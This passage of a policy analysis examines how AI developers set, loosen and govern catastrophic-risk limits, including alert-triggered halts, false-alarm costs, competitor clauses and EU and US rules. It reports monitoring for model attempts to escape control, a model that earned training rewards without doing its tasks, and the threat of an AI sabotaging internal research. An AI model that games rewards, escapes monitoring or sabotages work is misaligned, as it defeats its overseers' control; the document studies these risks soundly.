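One named person needs the authority to order a stop, because a group might still be disagreeing when the deadline passes. OpenAI alerts three teams, including the research team whose work could be paused, and its published account doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. But if nobody can dismiss an alert, the default is to pause. Control Room has a similar default. If the system fails, it blocks all requests for output from the models it covers. These included the models in frontier research when The Insider described it.

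The restart test is the part companies most often leave vague. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that a pause should last as long as a company needs to meet reasonable safety standards. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, similarly said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements.

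Anthropic's April freeze had the year's most easily checked test for restarting. Staff flagged more than 10% of the training tasks in use and had to recertify every repaired task before it could enter another run. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Such criteria are most useful if the company writes them before the halt. Once hundreds of researchers are waiting to resume, each proposed requirement visibly prolongs the wait, and managers will be tempted to choose ones they can meet quickly.

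Passing the 300 trials in the engineer's rule would show with 95% confidence that the model makes an attempt in fewer than about 1% of such situations, provided it behaves the same way outside the trials. If the model fails, the company may have to discard some training as well as pause it. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks. It then resumed from an earlier version that had not yet learned to do this.

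### The cost of false alarms

Halting by default will often stop harmless work. Suppose a company runs 100,000 research jobs a year, two of them involve a real attempt to escape control, and monitoring wrongly flags 1 job in 200. Staff would receive about 500 false alarms and at most two real ones.

The lost time could still be small. If each job takes ten hours and each false alarm stops one job for an hour, the company loses 500 hours out of a million, or 0.05%. Monitoring takes up far more computing than that, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the computing used by the model being monitored. Company-wide halts would lose much more time. Three false alarms a year that each stopped all frontier training for 11 days would take 33 days.

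How much a developer halts should therefore depend on the evidence. An unexplained alert can stop one job automatically. The developer should halt all similar runs only after a confirmed incident or a sign that the same cause could affect them. This rule may be too lenient if many copies of a model act together, because jobs nobody has flagged could be part of the same problem. A developer that runs agents in large groups would do better to stop the whole group at the first serious alert.

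A reviewer who has dismissed 250 false alarms in a row will also probably check the next alert less carefully. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training tasks as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissal. OpenAI's requirement of conclusive proof protects against careless dismissals only if alerts are rare enough for staff to investigate each one within 30 minutes. Otherwise OpenAI will have to accept many more pauses, improve the monitoring or loosen the rule.

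The best choice depends on how often the alarms are wrong. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts. With those two numbers, outsiders could judge whether halting by default disrupts work so much that OpenAI would abandon it during a busy launch schedule.

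## May a developer loosen its limits when competitors take more risk?

A developer that halts its work can't make its competitors halt too. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If they don't, a board may wonder why it should keep its own strict limits.

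The answer depends partly on whether the board limits absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk that a company's model poses, whatever other companies do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that would exist anyway. If an attacker plans a biological attack with the company's model but could have got the same help from a rival's model, the attack counts toward absolute risk but not marginal risk.

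The board in the worked example chose a marginal limit when it excluded attacks that would have succeeded without its models. If a rival released a model without safeguards, more attacks would succeed without the company's models, so they would be excluded too. The engineer's company could then weaken its own safeguards and still report that it was within its limit of 40 in a million.

### The argument for looser limits

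Anthropic makes the case in its July 2026 policy, in roughly these steps:

1. The total risk from AI depends on all developers, not on one.
2. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.
3. A developer's limits should therefore depend on what its competitors do.

Total risk depends on all developers, but this matters more for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker can choose among models, so if a rival offers equally good help without safeguards, strong safeguards on the engineer's model may prevent few attacks. But a rival's model that might escape human control doesn't make the engineer's model any less likely to escape. If the rival runs a risk of 300 in a million per year and her company runs 30, the total is about 330. If her company loosens its controls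 to match the rival's, the total rises to about 600.

There is some evidence that a leading developer influences the others. In a post on its new policy, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

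The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that story, replies that Anthropic's progress also spurs its competitors to go faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at GovAI, a research organisation, think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious. The halts of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are little evidence of what a developer would lose by stopping for a year. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

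The influence a developer would lose by stopping doesn't by itself justify looser limits, because greater risk from competitors can be a reason to tighten them. Suppose society accepts a total risk of catastrophe of 1,000 in a million per year from all developers together. If the other developers' share rises from 900 to 950, the share left for the careful developer falls from 100 to 50.

To justify looser limits, the developer would have to show that it lowers other companies' risk by more than it adds. If its models add 50 in a million, but its research and example cut the risk from each of four rivals from 250 to 200 in a million, the total falls by 150 in a million. If the rivals would have adopted the same practices anyway, the developer has only added 50. Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. If five companies reason this way, all five continue, although each might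 have preferred that they all stop.

### How small increases add up

A marginal limit can also fail when every company obeys it. Suppose five developers together pose a risk of 100 in a million per year, and each follows the rule that a new model may raise the existing total by at most 10%. Each releases a model every three months and raises the total by the full 10%. (These figures are invented.)

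| Releases so far | Time | Total risk per year, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 100 |
| 8 | About 5 months | 214 |
| 25 | 15 months | 1,083 |
| 49 | About 2½ years | 10,672, or just over 1% |

Every developer can truthfully say that each of its models made only a small difference. A fixed industry-wide limit of 200 in a million would have stopped the eighth release, but the 10% rule never stops any. A stricter 1% rule would only slow the growth in total risk, which would pass 200 in a million at the 70th release. The risk keeps growing because each developer treats its rivals' latest models as part of the risk that would exist anyway.

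Banks are also tempted to follow one another. The Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles let a bank refer to market benchmarks when it sets its limits, but the limits should not be based strictly on comparison with peers. They have to keep the bank within its own risk appetite, which must fit within its capacity to absorb losses, and the bank's capital doesn't grow when other banks take more risk.

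The rule doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. A frontier developer has no comparable capital to start from, and a cautious bank doesn't usually have to worry that its rivals will gain control of a dangerous technology. But a developer could follow the principle by choosing its tolerance first and using competitors' behaviour only to decide how to stay within it.

### What changed in Anthropic's policy

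Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an absolute standard, under which the company would keep the risks from its models below acceptable levels. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. It would delete a finished model's weights if it could not adequately protect them from theft, even with temporary measures.

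A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. The exception was narrower in the 2023 policy, which, according to GovAI, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

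Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on February 24, 2026, changed the default. Under the old policy, strict requirements applied unless Anthropic used the exception. Under the new one, Anthropic makes more modest promises and commits to stronger measures only if its competitors take them or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the modest promises now apply in that case instead of the strict requirements. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

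The policy lost three limits:

- Anthropic no longer says that it will refrain from training or deploying a model unless it can keep the risk acceptable, which had implied a commitment to pause.
- It no longer requires itself to have security against theft by state-level attackers once a model can dramatically accelerate AI research. That is now a recommendation for the industry.
- It no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned aims to acceptable levels.

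In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Its Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat and state whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board must approve the report if the argument about marginal risk plays a major role. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals against which it grades itself.

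These disclosures could embarrass Anthropic, but they don't prevent it from releasing a model. The company could report that the absolute risk was high, explain why it was going ahead, and still comply with its policy.

An appendix adds commitments for three situations. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning models past Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The commitment for the other situation, to match a competitor's better safeguard, applies regardless of the models' capabilities.

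| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
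| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this the most likely scenario and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. This scenario may already have arrived. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, when OpenAI was close behind or level, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lead. The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and its delay that month suggests it might do so.

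### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that the move away from an implied promise to pause is its biggest change. According to GovAI, he argues that the highest security standards are not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

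The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky sees an advantage in Risk Reports not being able to block a release, because this makes them more likely to be honest and complete.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they prefer an honest statement of what it will do. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing comparable reports. They point out that Anthropic could have made more promises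 that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, it follows that Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz is more critical. He objects that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Anthropic both promises a strong argument and judges whether it is strong, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He also worries that without a firm commitment, Anthropic won't maintain the practical ability to pause.

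Karnofsky's point about honesty is a good reason not to let a release depend on the company's report on itself. It is a weaker reason to have no binding limit, because outsiders could assess the risk and compare it with a limit chosen in advance.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements once it confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

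The last condition stops OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but beyond that, only the word "meaningfully" limits how far it could lower its standards in response to a rival. If the rival's safeguards let through half of all attempts, OpenAI's could let through 40%, or 200 times the 0.2% allowed in the worked example, and still be more protective.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on what the other developers do, which is close to Anthropic's present position.

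Meta's February 2025 framework can loosen without a clause like OpenAI's, because its "net new" test may leave less to assess each time a competitor releases a stronger model. This can happen without anyone at Meta deciding to accept more risk, whereas OpenAI's clause at least requires a decision that the public can see.

### The common limits proposed in November 2026

If every developer had to follow the same limit, none would need to guess how much risk the others were taking. In late November, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed limits of this kind.

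Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's essay on November 30. According to People Matters, they want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

To measure capability, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

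log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for how well the company's models predict tokens. Lower figures mean better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

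He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One possible condition is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He concedes four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers test on different text and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
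- It misses advances made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a small improvement could mean a large leap in intelligence.

A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by other methods. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its internal code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing development. He still prefers it to computing power, which misses gains in efficiency.

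A perplexity limit would be a capability threshold, not a risk tolerance. Pachocki says it was unclear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody could calculate how much risk a limit of 0.70 would allow.

OpenAI's proposal depends on agreement between companies. Diario TI reports that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

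Amodei would instead restrain developers by law. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how the limits would work. A qualified government agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

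Amodei concedes that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He presents Anthropic's own recent steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He proposes no values for the thresholds, so the agency would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Some critics want a stricter law. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

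An American law also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which applies the argument about careless competitors to countries. A US agency could use the same argument to loosen its thresholds whenever Chinese developers appeared to be taking more risk. Amodei proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its own controls on chip exports. Without such coordination, a national limit could hold American developers to a fixed level of risk while total risk worldwide kept rising.

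## Who may set, change or override a limit?

When a rival takes more risk, someone at the more careful company has to decide whether that justifies a looser limit. If the people who want to release a model can decide this alone, the limit doesn't constrain them. In the worked example, the biological team's design would have passed if the team had received the board's whole reserve, but the calculation doesn't determine who may allocate that reserve.

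A company can loosen a limit by amending the rule, by granting an exception for one case, or by interpreting its wording more generously. A generous interpretation is the hardest to notice because no document changes. A manager who decides that a model's help to novices isn't "significant" may loosen the limit as much as one who rewrites it.

### How banks divide the work

The Financial Stability Board wants banks to separate four jobs:

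- The board of directors approves the risk appetite, compares it with the risks the bank is running, and questions managers about anything outside it.
- The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help to draft the appetite and translate it into limits.
- The heads of business lines keep within their limits, report breaches promptly and don't interfere with the chief risk officer.
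- An independent assessor, such as internal audit, checks whether staff notice and report breaches and whether the whole arrangement works.

At some banks, managers approve the risk appetite and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. According to the Financial Stability Board, boards that approve the appetite tend to understand it better. It also wants supervisors to check that directors did not "rubber stamp" a proposal.

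A bank may raise one business line's limit if it stays within its total appetite, for example because another line takes less risk. The engineer's company could treat exceptions in the same way. Suppose her team wants to release a model whose safeguards let through 0.5% of attempts instead of 0.2%, and promises to fix them within 30 days. Without safeguards, the model would add 20,000 in a million per year, so the exception costs about 5 in a million:

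20,000 in a million × (0.5% − 0.2%) × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 5 in a million

The board's reserve of 10 in a million is large enough for two such exceptions a year. But allowing both would leave nothing for the unknown threat pathways the reserve was meant to cover, so the board, not the team, should decide.

The board also needs control over how staff measure risk. In the 2012 "London Whale" affair, JPMorgan Chase's traders breached a risk limit, then got back under it after the bank adopted a new model, developed in their own unit, that roughly halved their measured risk.

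### Decision rights at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy of July 8, 2026, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it. For an ordinary report, the board doesn't approve their decision, but they send it afterwards, with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's public mission.

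The board and the Trust must both approve a report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the role is major, so the two executives probably decide that. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and these always need the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions about models and receives reports of possible violations. Staff can instead report a violation to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a report about the officer can go to a board member. A bank's chief risk officer has some of the same duties, but interpreting words such as "significantly" gives an officer more freedom than applying a limit in dollars.

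The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes Anthropic's filing for its share sale. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The July policy doesn't give this committee any decision of its own.

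Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedures, not outcomes, so the reviewers could confirm that the two executives had approved a Risk Report and still not assess whether they should have. The Trust can request a deeper external review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Amodei wrote in November that outside evaluators had also begun working inside the company, a step that the voluntary White House accord of September encouraged across the industry.

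The chief executive can set limits that the policy doesn't contain. On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He hopes to formalize his recent voluntary steps over time. Until the board adopts such a limit, he may be able to lift it with another announcement.

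### Decision rights at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the leadership, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. The leadership can also act without the group's advice.

OpenAI's board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee, its role was to make recommendations to the full board, and the four directors leading it included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. Altman left the committee that September, and OpenAI gave it authority to delay releases. The committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an early reasoning model, and OpenAI promised them regular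 reports on later models. The 2025 framework also lets the board reverse the leadership's decisions.

OpenAI's board can stop a release, but the release doesn't need its approval. The power to stop a release works only if directors learn about a problem in time. With GPT-6 Astra, a committee that had waited for the formal Critical rating would have had two days to act.

OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 seems to have changed who prepares the evidence but left decision-making authority unchanged. OpenAI denies the report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the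 safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left. Neither article mentions a change to the advisory group, the leadership's final say or the board's committee.

### Approving a policy without adopting a risk level

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a level of catastrophic risk that its board has adopted. Anthropic's board approves only the policy, and OpenAI leaves its leadership to decide whether to accept residual risk. In its companion document for legal requirements, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but does not define those levels with a probability.

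Directors who have approved only a policy can ask whether managers followed it, but they can't compare the company's risk with an agreed maximum, as a bank's directors should. OpenAI does promise to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If directors see those conditions before a release, they can later ask why the company continued after one of them was met.

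### A security rule changed eight days before it applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective March 31, required stronger protection against theft, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. The standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

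Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. It gave separate reasons for the two dangers the standard addressed:

- For weapons, the threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was a likelier cause of that than theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not add much risk.
- For automated research, the threat was mainly that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

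Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but the small number of employees doesn't by itself show that the risk is low enough. In the worked example, a stolen model that reached every attacker would add a 2% risk of catastrophe a year. To keep the added risk within 40 in a million, the yearly chance of such a theft could be at most 0.2%. If 200 employees could steal the model, each could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of doing so and passing it on. This calculation is pessimistic, since a thief working for a government would probably not share the model with amateurs. Still, Anthropic could have included an estimate of this kind in its explanation, and it didn't.

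The timing could also be innocent, because staff study a rule most closely just before they have to apply it and are likely to find its mistakes then. Anthropic also narrowed its automated research threshold in July 2026, and still declared it met in November. But the reasons for the 2025 change concerned how attacks happen, and they would have been just as valid six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published version 2.1. An outsider can't tell whether the company had corrected an error or found that it could not meet the old standard in time.

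### Notice, independent approval and published exceptions

A company can make it harder to change a limit for convenience by announcing changes in advance, requiring approval from someone who doesn't manage the work, or publishing every exception.

| Protection | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | None. A new version may take effect on the day of publication | None |
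| Independent approval | The board approves changes after consulting the Trust | The leadership approves changes on the advisory group's recommendation, and the board can reverse its decisions |
| Published record | A change log, and an account in Risk Reports of noteworthy departures from described safeguards | A public announcement if OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a competitor |

Only a notice period would clearly have made a difference in May 2025. Anthropic's policy already required the board to approve changes, and the company published the new text with a list of differences. With 30 days' notice, the new exclusion would have taken effect on June 13. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for its May 22 release, delay that release by about three weeks, or openly declare an exception.

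The value of independent approval depends on what the approvers know. Directors get most of their information from the executives who propose a change, and may not recognise that a technical footnote matters. An outside security expert advising the board rather than the executives could have told the directors how many employees the footnote covered.

Anthropic has the more developed published record. In October 2024 it listed the ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, run tests that weren't designed to establish the required sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. It extended the testing interval from three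 months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic had defensible reasons for both changes, including that frequent deadlines led to worse tests. But publishing missed limits doesn't protect anyone if the company usually responds by loosening them.

A good record keeps the old wording so that readers can compare it with what happened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does this for the company's nonbinding goals. In February, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The archive gives the goal's original text, its deadline of January 1, 2027, and the date Anthropic considered it met, October 6, 2026. However, GovAI notes that Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of substantiated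 violations that involve a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

Mowshowitz argues that because Anthropic can change its policy at any time, the policy rests on trust and is better read as a plan than as a set of commitments. Notice periods and published records make a sudden change more visible and probably more embarrassing, but they don't remove the need for trust, since a company can also repeal the rules that require them.

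Requiring advance notice of a change keeps a wrong rule in force for longer. A test can become outdated within months, and a developer shouldn't have to keep using it during a notice period. The engineer's company could let managers tighten a limit immediately but require the board's approval and 30 days' public notice to loosen one. If waiting would be dangerous, the board could allow an exception with an expiry date, subtract its estimated risk from the reserve, and publish the reason within a week. The company could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it would have to disclose that it had made an exception.

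## What do laws and official codes require developers to specify?

Developers can usually repeal limits they set themselves. A law can make that harder and can specify what the limits must cover. The European Union's rules are the most demanding so far. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must define limits, decide whether its risk is acceptable, and hold a model back if it isn't. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their limits and follow them. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

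### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. The duty currently applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which included every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The details are in a code by independent experts. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a developer must decide whether a risk is acceptable:

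1. It defines measurable risk tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It justifies the tiers by explaining how they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It adds a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around.
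4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
5. If they are not, it does not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale.

The fifth step covers development and use as well as release. The requirement to judge the overall risk is the closest any of these rules comes to mandating a risk appetite.

The Code requires tiers for four dangers: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The companies' own policies don't set thresholds for all four. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have signed the Code, so they need tiers for these dangers in the frameworks they send to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees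 the rules.

The developer still chooses the acceptable level of risk. The Code requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, but allows a verbal one such as "moderate". One company could accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and another a 1 in 100 chance, and both could complete all five steps.

The developer also chooses the size of the safety margin, which the Code requires only to be "appropriate" for the risk. That choice can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In an invented example, the engineer's company sets a tier at 3 percentage points of added success on a laboratory task, and its new model adds 2.2 points. With a margin of 0.5 points, the company would treat the tier as reached at 2.5 points, so the model stays below it. With a margin of 1 point, the tier is reached at 2 points, so the model needs stronger safeguards.

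The second step limits this freedom somewhat. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A company that accepted a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe would have to defend that choice to officials. It could describe the risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number, though officials could ask it to define the word.

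The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

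### What a compliant framework could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into a policy. METR wrote it for an imaginary company, left some parts blank, and doesn't claim it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

For cyberattacks, the November 2025 version has two tiers. A model reaches the first if it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the second if it does the same for 40-hour challenges. At the first tier, the company must protect the model from theft by most attackers and check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. At the second, the company's security must withstand sophisticated state attackers, and only closely vetted customers may use those abilities. An engineer could check most of these conditions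 without deciding what "acceptable" means.

A model reaches the tier for chemical and biological weapons if its help "significantly increases" a non-expert's chance of success. Because that phrase is vague, METR compares the new model with named ones. The company presumes that its model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4 or other models whose developers had already taken precautions. Before the company can release such a model, testers must attack it for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The engineer's model would have failed this test, because outsiders found a way past all its safeguards within 2,000 hours.

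METR's example sets clear limits, but METR doesn't state a tolerance from which it derived them. Between August and November 2025, METR raised the threshold for one tier of automated AI research from projects that take an expert eight hours to projects that take 40, and strengthened the security required at that tier. METR based both versions on the same Code, which allows either figure.

Overall risk is the least developed part of the template. METR's August draft listed several possible ways to judge it, including a tolerance, taken from Campos and colleagues, of a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure. The November draft dropped that example and kept only a suggestion to multiply likelihood by impact. A company that filled in the rest of the template would still have to decide how high a result it could accept.

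### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' main duties are to publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. In the bill's text (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature states its aim as "more transparency" and says that collective safety will depend partly on developers.

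Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closely in line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to describe in detail how they define thresholds, apply safeguards, and review both before a release or extensive internal use. But a company can meet this requirement with a description as loose as "we require safeguards for models that provide meaningful help".

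New York's law uses the same severity threshold for a catastrophe as California's, and both laws count only a "foreseeable and material" risk. "Material" could mean almost any probability. The engineer could not tell from either law whether the 1 in 50,000 risk her colleagues estimated is material, or whether the company may accept it.

New York's definition handles marginal risk more carefully than some developers do. It excludes information only if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't disregard a danger just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

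| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
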